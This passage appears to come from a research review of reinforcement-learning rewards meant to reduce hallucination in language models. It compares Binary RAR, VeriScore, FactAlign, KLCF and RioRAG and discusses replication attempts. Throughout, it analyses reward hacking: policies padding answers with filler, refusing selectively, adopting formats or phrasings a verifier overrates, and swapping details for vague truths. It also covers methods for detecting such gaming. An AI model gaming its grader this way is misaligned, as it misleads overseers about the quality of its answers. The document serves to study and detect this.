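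The researchers also tested the models with prompts that required an answer. Accuracy after training was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly higher than before, so the refusals don't reflect lost knowledge. A rough version of the test for honest refusals also suggests that the refusals were highly selective. Assuming the model gave the same answers under both prompts to the questions it had attempted, it was right on only about 5% of the PopQA questions it had declined, compared with 40% of those it had attempted. For GPQA, the figures are about 17% and 61%.

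The researchers attribute this to the starting model and the KL penalty. Qwen3 could already express uncertainty, and the smallest change that earns a high reward is to keep confident correct answers and replace doubtful ones. This is plausible, but the reward itself gives the model no incentive to stop there. A longer training run or a weaker penalty could make the model refuse more questions that it usually gets right.

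### Variants that policies exploited

The researchers also trained on three modified rewards. All three led to worse trade-offs between hallucination and general quality than Binary RAR.

| Reward | How an answer can gain | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore precision, turned into 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 | With 8 of 20 claims supported, five filler claims raise precision from 0.40 to 0.52 | Sensitivity to style and worse general quality |
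| Share of claims that the documents don't contradict | Harmless claims dilute contradicted ones | Less relevant but correct statements, and a lower AlpacaEval score |
| Rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10 | A style the verifier prefers adds a point or two | Exploitation of the verifier's bias towards certain styles |

The second result is direct evidence that filler appeared during training. The third may depend on the prompt, which defined the rating as the verifier's confidence that the answer contained no factual error. An assured tone could raise that confidence without making the answer more accurate.

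These runs also show that a binary score isn't enough to prevent gaming. The thresholded reward was binary too, but it allowed some errors, so a policy could still offset unsupported claims with safe ones. The runs didn't test a reward that checks each claim separately and gives 1 only if the documents contradict none of them. That test would show whether Binary RAR's advantage comes from judging the answer as a whole or from allowing no errors.

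### Was VeriScore a fair opponent?

According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the VeriScore reward encouraged the model to add irrelevant facts and replace informative details with trivially true statements. In one of the paper's examples, the VeriScore-trained model gives superficial, high-level text, while the Binary RAR model gives structured, detailed guidance. In another, Qwen3-8B makes errors about Connecticut and Rhode Island before Binary RAR training. After training, it avoids those errors and adds relevant examples of states named after royalty. The researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how common the difference is. The fall in AlpacaEval scores is stronger evidence that answers got worse.

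But this baseline differs from the method that Chen and colleagues developed at Meta. The Binary RAR paper describes the baseline as the percentage of correct claims, and mentions no relevance or detail term in its main text or appendix. In the Meta study, a precision-only reward had also led to a low win rate, which the relevance term raised. Binary RAR beat a plain VeriScore reward, but the comparison didn't test whether it would beat a well-balanced one.

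The researchers also stopped the VeriScore run earlier, at 1,000 steps, while the others typically ran for 2,000. They had planned to stop a run if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, and the reported VeriScore model had already lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score. More training with VeriScore might have reduced hallucination further, but it would probably have lowered quality further too.

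The stopping rule used the same benchmarks that the paper reports as evidence of preserved ability. That would make any method look safer than it would be without such monitoring. Binary RAR still did well, since it apparently ran about twice as long as VeriScore without losing more than 10% on any of these benchmarks.

### A later comparison with little gain

Luo and colleagues used five models to compare Binary RAR with a VeriScore reward that included detail and relevance terms. Average F1@K differed by less than 0.7 points for every model, with Binary RAR ahead on three and VeriScore on two. These results give no sign that either reward has a large advantage in factuality. F1@K doesn't measure relevance, so they can't show whether one reward produced more useful answers.

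The two papers' results differ most on biographies, where both papers tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The original study's precision figures are 100% minus its hallucination rates.

| Study and model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 48.3 | 54.2 |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 30.7 | 29.7 | 29.6 |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Qwen3-4B | 18.1 | 38.9 | 53.5 |
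| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 23.1 | 23.2 |

Qwen3-8B gained 30 points in the earlier study but lost one in the later study. Different graders could explain some of this, since Luo and colleagues searched for each claim and used GPT-5 throughout. But a different grader alone is unlikely to hide the removal of three quarters of the incorrect claims. It is more likely that the policies in the later study changed much less in training.

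Luo and colleagues were testing these rewards as baselines for their own method, and may have put less effort into tuning them. They give the baselines' formulas but not the KL coefficient or number of training steps. They trained their own method on Reddit questions that ask for explanations, and if they used the same prompts for the baselines, those models would have had little training on biographies. On one benchmark, Factory, Binary RAR did make Qwen3-8B more cautious, raising precision from 62.0% to 67.6% while lowering recall from 82.7% to 73.1%.

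By contrast, the two Llama models' average recall rose by 12 to 13 points under Binary RAR with no gain in precision, so they made more claims. The shared training procedure is a likelier cause than either reward, because an all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for extra claims and the VeriScore reward produced nearly the same increase.

Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five methods they tried, and Binary RAR was not among them. So far, only the group that designed Binary RAR has reported large gains from it. A fair replication would use the original prompts and KL coefficients, add a relevance term to the VeriScore baseline, and train both policies for the same number of steps.

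## Can a reward count what an answer leaves out?

Omissions are easy to measure when people agree on which facts a good answer should contain, because recall is then the share of those facts that the answer covers. For "What is the capital of Norway?", the list contains one fact. There is no agreed list for "Tell me a bio of Mary I of England". Any list would include her accession, but historians could disagree about which of her ministers to include, and the best selection depends on the reader. A verifier can check a claim with one good document, but to find omissions it needs some standard for what a complete answer contains.

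Researchers have tried three substitutes for the missing list: a target number of facts, a checklist of facts that the model produced before training, and a checklist drawn from web pages. Suppose two biographies of Mary each contain 20 claims, all supported. One explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen, while the other describes her clothes and musical tastes instead. With a target of K = 20, both have a perfect F1@K. On a ten-item checklist of the main events in her life, the first might cover eight items and the second three, giving recalls of 0.8 and 0.3.

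### A target number of facts

F1@K strongly rewards extra claims until an answer has K supported ones, and then behaves much like plain precision. Suppose an answer has S supported claims out of T. By the earlier formulas, while S is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above S/(T + K). Once S reaches K, that threshold rises to roughly S/T.

The table shows what this means for answers with 75% precision and K = 100.

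| Supported claims | Total claims | Recall | F1@100 | Another claim helps if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 90 | 120 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 120 | 160 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Adding a claim to the shortest answer raises the expected reward even if the claim is probably unsupported. Between the last two rows, 30 more supported claims don't increase the reward.

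*FactAlign* uses F1@100 as a training target because a model could easily exploit precision alone. Its algorithm, an extension of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. An answer is desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75. Each sentence also gets a label, and is desirable only if all its claims are supported.

The cut-off for whole answers requires a minimum number of claims, whatever the question. An answer with 60 claims, all supported, scores exactly 0.75 and is labelled undesirable. An answer with 100 supported and 66 unsupported claims scores just over 0.75 and is labelled desirable, although the sentence labels still discourage its errors.

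The next table gives the published results on LongFact prompts, each with an added request for as many details and examples as possible. The claim counts are estimates from average precision and average answer size.

| Starting model | F1@100 | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4 → 79.6 | 52 → 108 | 15 → 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4 → 78.3 | 61 → 84 | 21 → 23 |
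| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9 → 78.5 | 87 → 104 | 34 → 29 |

Gemma's large gain came mostly from writing more, since its supported and unsupported claims both roughly doubled. Two of the three models ended just above 100 supported claims, where recall stops rising. This is consistent with the models learning to aim for 100, but three models are too few to show that they did. The training mixture also included general preference data, which tends to lengthen answers and raised Gemma's F1@100 to 68.9 without any factuality data.

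The paper's printed formula for recall counts all claims, so even fabricated ones would count toward the target. This is probably a misprint, because for the untrained Gemma model, counting only supported claims gives an F1@100 of about 62, close to the reported figure, while counting all claims gives about 72.

Amatya and colleagues retested the released Llama model and its starting model together on 190 prompts. F1@100 rose by 2.68 points (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.15), compared with a published gain of 7.3. The total stayed near 46 claims per answer, so the improvement came from better claims rather than more of them. The starting model's answers had only about 31 supported claims each, so adding claims with as little as a 21% chance of support would have raised the expected F1@100. The released model didn't add such claims, at least on these prompts.

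Their own attempt to retrain Gemma lowered F1@100 by 2.64 points. Answers contained anywhere from 1 to 253 claims. On average, they became shorter, while the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. This run left out the general preference data, and *FactAlign*'s own version without that data also ended slightly below its starting score. That version often repeated itself, but the repetition looks more like overfitting than gaming because the score fell.

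*FactAlign* argues that F1 is harder to exploit than precision, but doesn't test whether its models learned to add filler. The relevance filter described earlier flagged about the same share of claims as irrelevant in the Llama 3.1 version that Amatya and colleagues trained as in the untrained model, so the F1 target did not noticeably increase filler in that single, small-scale run.

### A checklist of what the model already knows

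*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from Baidu, replaces the target number with specific facts. Its method, KLCF, prepares a checklist for each training question in four steps:

1. The base model, which has had no instruction training, answers the question eight times.
2. A model trained for claim extraction splits the answers into claims.
3. A verifier checks each claim against ten passages from a local copy of Wikipedia.
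4. The system keeps the supported claims, then removes duplicates and unimportant items.

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this reduced an average of 38 true claims per question to a checklist of 11.

During training, another model marks each checklist item as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If the counts are C, X and M, the two checklist rewards are

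recall = C/(C + X + M)

precision = C/(C + X)

Suppose an answer covers six of ten expected facts and contradicts none. Trying a seventh raises recall by 0.1 if the policy gets it right and lowers precision by 0.14 if it gets it wrong. If the two rewards have equal weight, trying is worthwhile only when the policy is at least 59% sure. Unlike F1@K, this reward discourages wild guesses about the expected facts even when the answer is short.

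The checklist can't be used to check claims about anything it doesn't cover, so KLCF adds a truthfulness model, a copy of the base model trained further on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. It gives each claim in the answer a score from 0 to 1, and the reward uses the average. On a test set with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, it classified 83% correctly.

The next table compares rewards for the 14-billion-parameter model. LongWiki is the part of HalluLens that asks for long answers based on Wikipedia. The benchmarks have no checklists, so recall here is recall at K, with K = 32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact. All figures are percentages.

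| Factuality reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.1 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 68.5 |
| FActScore | 53.2 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 69.0 |
| Checklist only | 67.8 | 42.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 79.3 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 68.1 | 55.2 | 77.6 | 70.4 |

The checklist alone raised recall and slightly lowered precision. The truthfulness score alone had much the same effect as a precision reward, and on LongWiki it cut recall by almost half. Together they improved all four figures. The paper states that FActScore rewards consistently trade recall for precision, but in this table that happened only on LongWiki.

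A simpler reward came close to KLCF. Li and the other Baidu researchers also took a model that had already had supervised training and trained it with FActScore plus a reward for the number of claims. F1@64 on LongFact was 68.5 with that reward and 69.2 with KLCF. The simpler reward was slightly ahead on Factory, and KLCF led by four points on LongWiki. Recall at K doesn't depend on which facts an answer contains, so these scores can't show whether the checklist taught the model to include the important ones. A judge model did prefer KLCF's answers more often, with a win rate of 79.3% on LongFact against 70.3% for the simpler reward. The judge's instructions mentioned comprehensiveness, but its preference is weak evidence about whether an answer left out particular facts.

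KLCF's clearest advantage is speed. Scoring the answers in one training step took 127 seconds with KLCF and 1,056 seconds with FActScore, which relied on outside searches. The whole step took 212 seconds with KLCF and 1,141 seconds with FActScore. Preparing the checklists and models for KLCF took about 20 hours, but the time saved in training would make up for that after roughly 78 steps.

### What a policy could exploit in KLCF

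A fact can enter the checklist only if it appears in at least one of the base model's eight samples. A fact that appears in 10% of the model's answers has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, chance of being included, and one that appears in 2% has a 15% chance. The reward doesn't penalize the policy for omitting a fact that isn't on the checklist. The researchers accept part of this limit deliberately, since they want training to draw out facts the model has already learned rather than teach it new ones.

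The checklist also doesn't reward being selective. A policy could match more items by mentioning many plausible facts, as long as the truthfulness model accepts them. KLCF's length penalty starts at 850 tokens, but responses grew from about 100 tokens to 700 during training, so the penalty hardly applied.

Filler can raise the average truthfulness score the same way it raises precision. The truthfulness model's training data also left out claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, which outnumbered the refuted ones by more than four to one. The model may therefore be poor at recognizing fabrications about obscure subjects. Because it runs no searches, the policy can't phrase a claim so that a search returns supporting pages, but it could still learn phrasings that the model overrates.

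These are predictions, because the paper didn't test for any of these shortcuts. During training, the average truthfulness score rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while precision on LongFact rose by only two points. That gap is a reason to look for exploitation but doesn't prove it, because the two figures come from different prompts and the benchmark also counts unsettled claims as errors. LongWiki precision rose by 12 points, which suggests that much of the improvement was real. However, the same large Qwen model labelled the truthfulness model's training data and verified claims in the final evaluation, so a style of claim that it wrongly accepts could have passed both checks.

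### Key facts from retrieved pages

The third approach suits models that read web pages before answering. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines informativeness as how much of the key evidence in those pages an answer covers. Its method, RioRAG, asks a language model for several relevant points from each page, with each fact unit, or "nugget", written as one sentence. A second prompt merges duplicates, drops irrelevant points and combines the rest into a checklist. The basic reward, s, is the share of the checklist that the answer covers.

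This reward would favour long answers, so RioRAG reduces it once an answer's length l passes a threshold l₀:

r = s · exp[−k · ((l − l₀)/τ)^m]

The constants k, τ and m control how quickly the reward falls. In an invented example, l₀ and τ are both 500 words, k = 1 and m = 2. A 500-word answer that covers eight of ten points scores 0.80. Extending it to 700 words to cover a ninth point lowers the score to 0.77. The length adjustment applies only to the final answer, not to the model's reasoning.

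Wang, Ren and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions that ask for explanations. The table shows the models' results on LongFact and RAGChecker, a benchmark for answers based on retrieved documents. Fact recall is the percentage of reference facts that an answer includes, and density is the number of facts relative to the answer's length. Hallucination covers incorrect claims that no retrieved page supports.

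| Method | LongFact: fact recall | LongFact: density | RAGChecker: fact recall | RAGChecker: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pages, no training | 49.6 | 53.5 | 38.3 | 37.0 |
| Supervised version of GopherCite | 63.2 | 119.7 | 62.6 | 29.2 |
| DPO | 62.8 | 102.7 | 61.2 | 27.8 |
| RioRAG | 72.8 | 138.8 | 66.3 | 20.9 |
| RioRAG without length adjustment | 56.2 | 91.3 | – | – |

RioRAG did best on all four measures, but its LongFact recall isn't comparable with the earlier results. Wang, Ren and colleagues describe LongFact as having reference facts for each question, while *FactAlign* and KLCF use it as a set of prompts and measure recall against K.

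Extracting points from one page at a time seems to matter. When the researchers built the checklist directly from full pages, fact recall was 37.0, lower than without training. Recall was 54.7 with a 32-billion-parameter judge that scored each answer directly, still well below RioRAG's.

Of the three methods, only RioRAG has a direct test of a suspected shortcut during training. Without the length adjustment, answers became much longer while the reward stayed almost unchanged. Wang, Ren and colleagues call this reward hacking, but gaming a reward normally raises it. Their result is better evidence that a coverage reward fails to discourage padding than that padding increased the reward. With the adjustment, answers grew longer and then shorter while the reward remained stable.

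The paper doesn't test whether the policy exploited the checklist in other ways. The reward has no term for precision, so a false statement doesn't lower the reward if the answer stays within the length allowed without penalty and still covers the same points. The lower hallucination rate suggests that this wasn't a major problem here, perhaps because copying from the supplied pages was the easiest way to cover the checklist. But copying also carries over the pages' mistakes. If several pages repeat an error, the merging step can turn it into a checklist item, and an answer that corrects the error then scores lower than one that repeats it.

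## How can one tell a more truthful model from one that has learned the grader?

A model's score can rise in training because its answers contain fewer errors or because they suit the grader better. To tell these apart, researchers can score the answers with a test not used in training. A more truthful model should do better on that test too, whereas a trick that works on one grader should bring little or no gain on another.

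### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on five published methods in October 2026. The original papers had used different base models, test prompts and metrics, so their gains weren't comparable. Amatya's team used each method separately to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. VeriScore graded long answers to 495 biography prompts and 253 Alpaca Fact instructions, and GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA and 817 TruthfulQA questions.

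The table gives the results in percent. "Relevant F1" is F1@K computed after removing off-topic claims, with K = 20 for biographies and K = 19 for Alpaca Fact.

| Model | Biographies: precision | Biographies: relevant F1 | Alpaca Fact: precision | Alpaca Fact: relevant F1 | SimpleQA: correct | TruthfulQA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 32.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 3.4 | 41.6 |
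| FLAME | 33.8 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 3.2 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 32.6 | 59.8 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 29.1 | 58.2 | 50.0 | 3.2 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 34.2 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 5.2 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 17.0 |

No method improved significantly on the short questions, and FactGRPO and FAITH did far worse than the untrained model on TruthfulQA. On the long tasks, only two gains were significant, both on biographies. With off-topic claims removed, FAITH's precision was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model, but this is because its answers were nearly empty, with an average of only 0.4 supported claims per biography. The other gain was in FactGRPO's relevant F1, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342.

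FactGRPO's biographies averaged 9.0 relevant supported claims, down from 10.6, so its gain doesn't mean that they became more informative. This loss hardly affects F1@20 because recall stops rising at 20 claims. Judging by the recall figures, about 1.4 of the 1.6 lost claims were in excess of the 20 that count in any one answer.

The reward probably didn't cause the 0.017 gain either. Before off-topic claims were removed, F1@20 was 0.370 for the untrained model, 0.394 after supervised training and 0.383 after reinforcement learning. An earlier FactGRPO run, which lacked only the relevance term, scored 0.014 higher in relevant F1 than the final run, so the gain is about as large as the difference between two very similar training runs.

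### What the FactGRPO reproduction can rule out

FactGRPO had far less training than the model Chen and colleagues describe. The table compares their work with the first run of the reproduction.

| | Chen and colleagues | Reproduction, first run |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning steps | About 3,700 | 400 (11%) |
| Weights trained | All | A rank-32 adapter |
| Processors | 40 | 2 |
| Biographies: precision (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
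| Biographies: supported claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Alpaca Fact: precision (%) | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| Alpaca Fact: supported claims | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model. Training changes only these weights, which saves memory but may limit how much the policy can change.

The reproduction used a tenth of the training, and its precision gains average about a tenth of the published ones, as one might expect. But supported claims fell instead of rising, and in the second run, which used the full reward, biography precision ended slightly below the untrained model's. The average reward hardly rose, so the policy had learned little from the grader, good or bad. The study therefore doesn't refute the Meta result with the full training budget, and it can't show what kinds of gaming a full run would produce.

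Luo and colleagues used a reward with the same three terms. They saw a clear gain in F1@K for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller gain of 1.7 points for Qwen3-14B, and no gain for the two smaller Qwen3 models. The outcome evidently depends on the starting model or the details of training as well as on the reward.

The results for the other methods have similar limits. Amatya and colleagues used adapters throughout and trained each of these methods once for the common benchmark. Their statistical tests resample the prompts, so a significant result is unlikely to depend on the choice of prompts, but it might not hold in a second training run.

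### Scoring every answer with every reward

Amatya and colleagues also scored the models' answers with all five training rewards. A model that had become more truthful should score higher than the untrained model under most of them, while one that had only learned its own grader should do so only under the reward it was trained on.

FLAME and FactAlign learn from ranked or labelled answers, so their rewards are implicit. The implied reward for an answer is β · log(π/π_ref), which is high if training made the answer more probable. In the table, the first row gives the untrained model's scores, and the other rows give differences from those scores. An asterisk marks a significant difference. The rewards use different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

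| Answers from | FLAME reward | FactAlign reward | KnowRL reward | FactGRPO reward | FAITH reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.13 | −1.15 | −0.392 | −1.000 | 3.85 |
| FLAME | −0.09* | −0.25* | +0.050* | 0.000 | +2.16 |
| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05* | +0.026 | 0.000 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12* | +0.03 | +0.004 | 0.000 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40* | −2.24* | −0.349* | +1.028* | −3.97 |

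The table omits FAITH's answers, which were too short for a fair comparison. No trained model scored higher than the untrained one under all five rewards. FLAME's answers scored lower than the untrained model's under FLAME's own reward, but higher under KnowRL's and FAITH's.

Formatting explains why FactGRPO looks like the clearest case of a model that has learned its grader. Its reward gives −1 to any answer without the required layout, which the other models never used. FactGRPO used it in 83% of biographies and 60% of Alpaca Fact answers. On precision, the main part of the reward, FactGRPO's biographies were no better than the untrained model's.

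Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards credit length, format or brevity instead of factuality. The FactGRPO column supports this for format. The other columns are harder to interpret because reinforcement learning or preference training had barely changed most of the models, so there was little improvement to detect. Three of the columns also show reward per thousand words. FAITH's reward gives one score to a whole answer, so an answer half as long with the same score gets twice the reward per thousand words. Scoring fully trained models without the format rule would be a clearer test.

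### How measurement choices move the scores

The choice of K can change a score much more than training did. Amatya and colleagues recalculated F1@K for one set of biographies, setting K in turn to the median claim count of each of several pools of models. Here, FactGRPO refers to the first run.

| Pool | K | Untrained | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
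| Nine models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| One model | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The very short answers from the five versions of FAITH lowered the median to 5. At K = 5, the untrained model scores 0.11 higher than at K = 29, although its answers are identical. FactGRPO stays ahead of the untrained model in every row, but only by 0.016 to 0.028. Its significant gain in relevant F1 disappears at K = 23, the median when the pool includes its final run.

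Claim extraction adds noise too, since it varies between runs. When Amatya and colleagues graded one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts, the two scores differed by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 5.0). Their first estimate of FactAlign's gain, 2.7 points, came from comparing scores from separate sessions, so noise alone could have produced it. When they later graded both models in one session and compared them prompt by prompt, the gain was larger than the noise.

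A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. FactAlign's released code tests models on a 2026 version of LongFact instead of the 2024 version, and this difference changes scores by about 19 points for the same model weights.

Grading answers to short questions doesn't require claim extraction, but it still requires a judge. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6% and FactGRPO's from 23.1% to 29.4%, so the gap between them remained large. FactAlign's lead over the untrained model shrank from 1.9 points to 0.3.

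### Checking the training verifier against other judges

All these tests compare finished models. Testing at regular intervals during training can also show when a policy starts to exploit its verifier. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI, did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A verifier checked each answer against a rubric, with criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met.

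They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical or science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three other models graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics. The main measure was

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / all newly credited criteria

where each criterion counts in proportion to its weight. A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier accepts it now but rejected it 25 steps earlier.

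| Training verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medicine, 76% science | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A high rate of mistakes among new credits does not by itself prove exploitation. Borderline criteria can pass at one checkpoint and fail at the next, so new credits probably include an unusually high proportion of verifier mistakes. That proportion could also rise because real improvement was running out. But the policy trained with the weak verifier also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score at step 450 was 31.6%.

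The strong verifier may have made fewer mistakes than its exploitation rate suggests. It agreed with human experts about as well as the individual panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 incorrect credits by type. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the verifier accepted something the answer implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic. The proportions were similar for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

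A verifier that reads search results could make the same kinds of mistake. It might accept "born in Oslo in 1956" when a page confirms only the city, or a claim about a person's career because a page discusses the same career in general terms. The rubric study makes it plausible that a policy would learn to exploit these errors, but it didn't test a reward that checks claims by search.

The method would need two changes for such a test. A rubric stays the same throughout training, but the claims change with every answer, so researchers would have to track whether other verifiers reject a growing share of all the claims that the training verifier accepts. The other verifiers would also need to run their own searches, so that they don't share the errors in the training verifier's search results.

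A better verifier can't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judge models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long, and the judges rated them more complete but less accurate and less relevant. The instructions used without the rubric may partly explain the reversal, because they told the judges to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer.

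About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for containing something, and only 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Plain precision has the opposite imbalance, since it penalizes false claims but not omissions. Even a perfect verifier would credit the garden-design facts in the Diego Suarez biography.

Researchers can also plant a known bias in a judge and see whether a policy learns to exploit it, as in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verifiers, reports that policies in one such experiment exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent that worked without information from the judge flagged all six runs. If timings are similar for search-grounded rewards, a 400-step run like FactGRPO's could end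 before some forms of gaming appear.

The review also gives a reason not to rely only on other models as judges. In another study, policies trained with judges that reason before grading learned to fool the separate "gold" judge as well. They reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

### A report that would expose gaming

Suppose researchers train six models from the same starting point, and each model's precision on 100 biography prompts rises from 50% to 75%, as measured by the training grader. The next table shows invented results from further checks. The claim counts are averages over all 100 prompts, and a refusal counts as zero claims. From left to right, each of the last three columns counts only the claims that passed the previous check.

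| Model | Refusals | Unsupported | Supported | Relevant | Supported by a second source | True and useful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| A: filters out errors | 0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| B: makes fewer claims | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| C: refuses most prompts | 60 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| D: adds filler | 0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
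| E: words claims to suit the search | 0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| F: replaces details with vague statements | 0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

Only model A has removed errors without losing useful content. The supported and unsupported counts show that model B dropped three quarters of its supported claims. They also show a loss in model C, but the refusal count is needed to see that C still writes full biographies when it answers. Model D has the most supported claims, but only the relevance check shows that it tells the reader less about the person than the untrained model does.

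An evaluation that reports how often a model refuses should also report how many questions it answers correctly. In the common benchmark, FLAME raised accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1% to 21.5% by attempting 149 questions instead of 188, and it got 32 right instead of 34. The model became somewhat more selective about which questions it answered, but it gained no knowledge.

Checking claims against the second source exposes model E if the search of that source doesn't depend on how the claim is worded. For a biography, the checker could retrieve pages from a different index by the person's name. Some claims will lose support whenever the source changes, so model E's loss has to be compared with the untrained model's. Here the untrained model loses support for one relevant claim in ten, while model E loses it for five in ten.

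Model F passes every automatic check in the table because its vague statements are relevant and true. People who compare its answers with the untrained model's would notice that "born in Oslo in 1956" has become "born in Norway". If they look for evidence themselves, they can also catch a popular error that appears in both sources. If they use only the verifier's documents, they can confirm only that the verifier interpreted those documents correctly.

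People can check a sample of the claims. If they check one accepted claim from each of 200 answers and find that 90% are true, the standard error is about two percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about three points, so the check could reliably detect a difference of ten points but not one of two. Taking one claim per answer matters because errors in the same answer are often related. People could also check a sample of rejected claims to estimate how many true statements the grader penalizes.

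The report should also include results from before and after reinforcement learning, so that readers don't blame the reward for an effect of supervised training, such as FAITH's collapse. Repeating each training run would show how much results vary by chance, and grading all the answers in one session would reduce noise from the grader.
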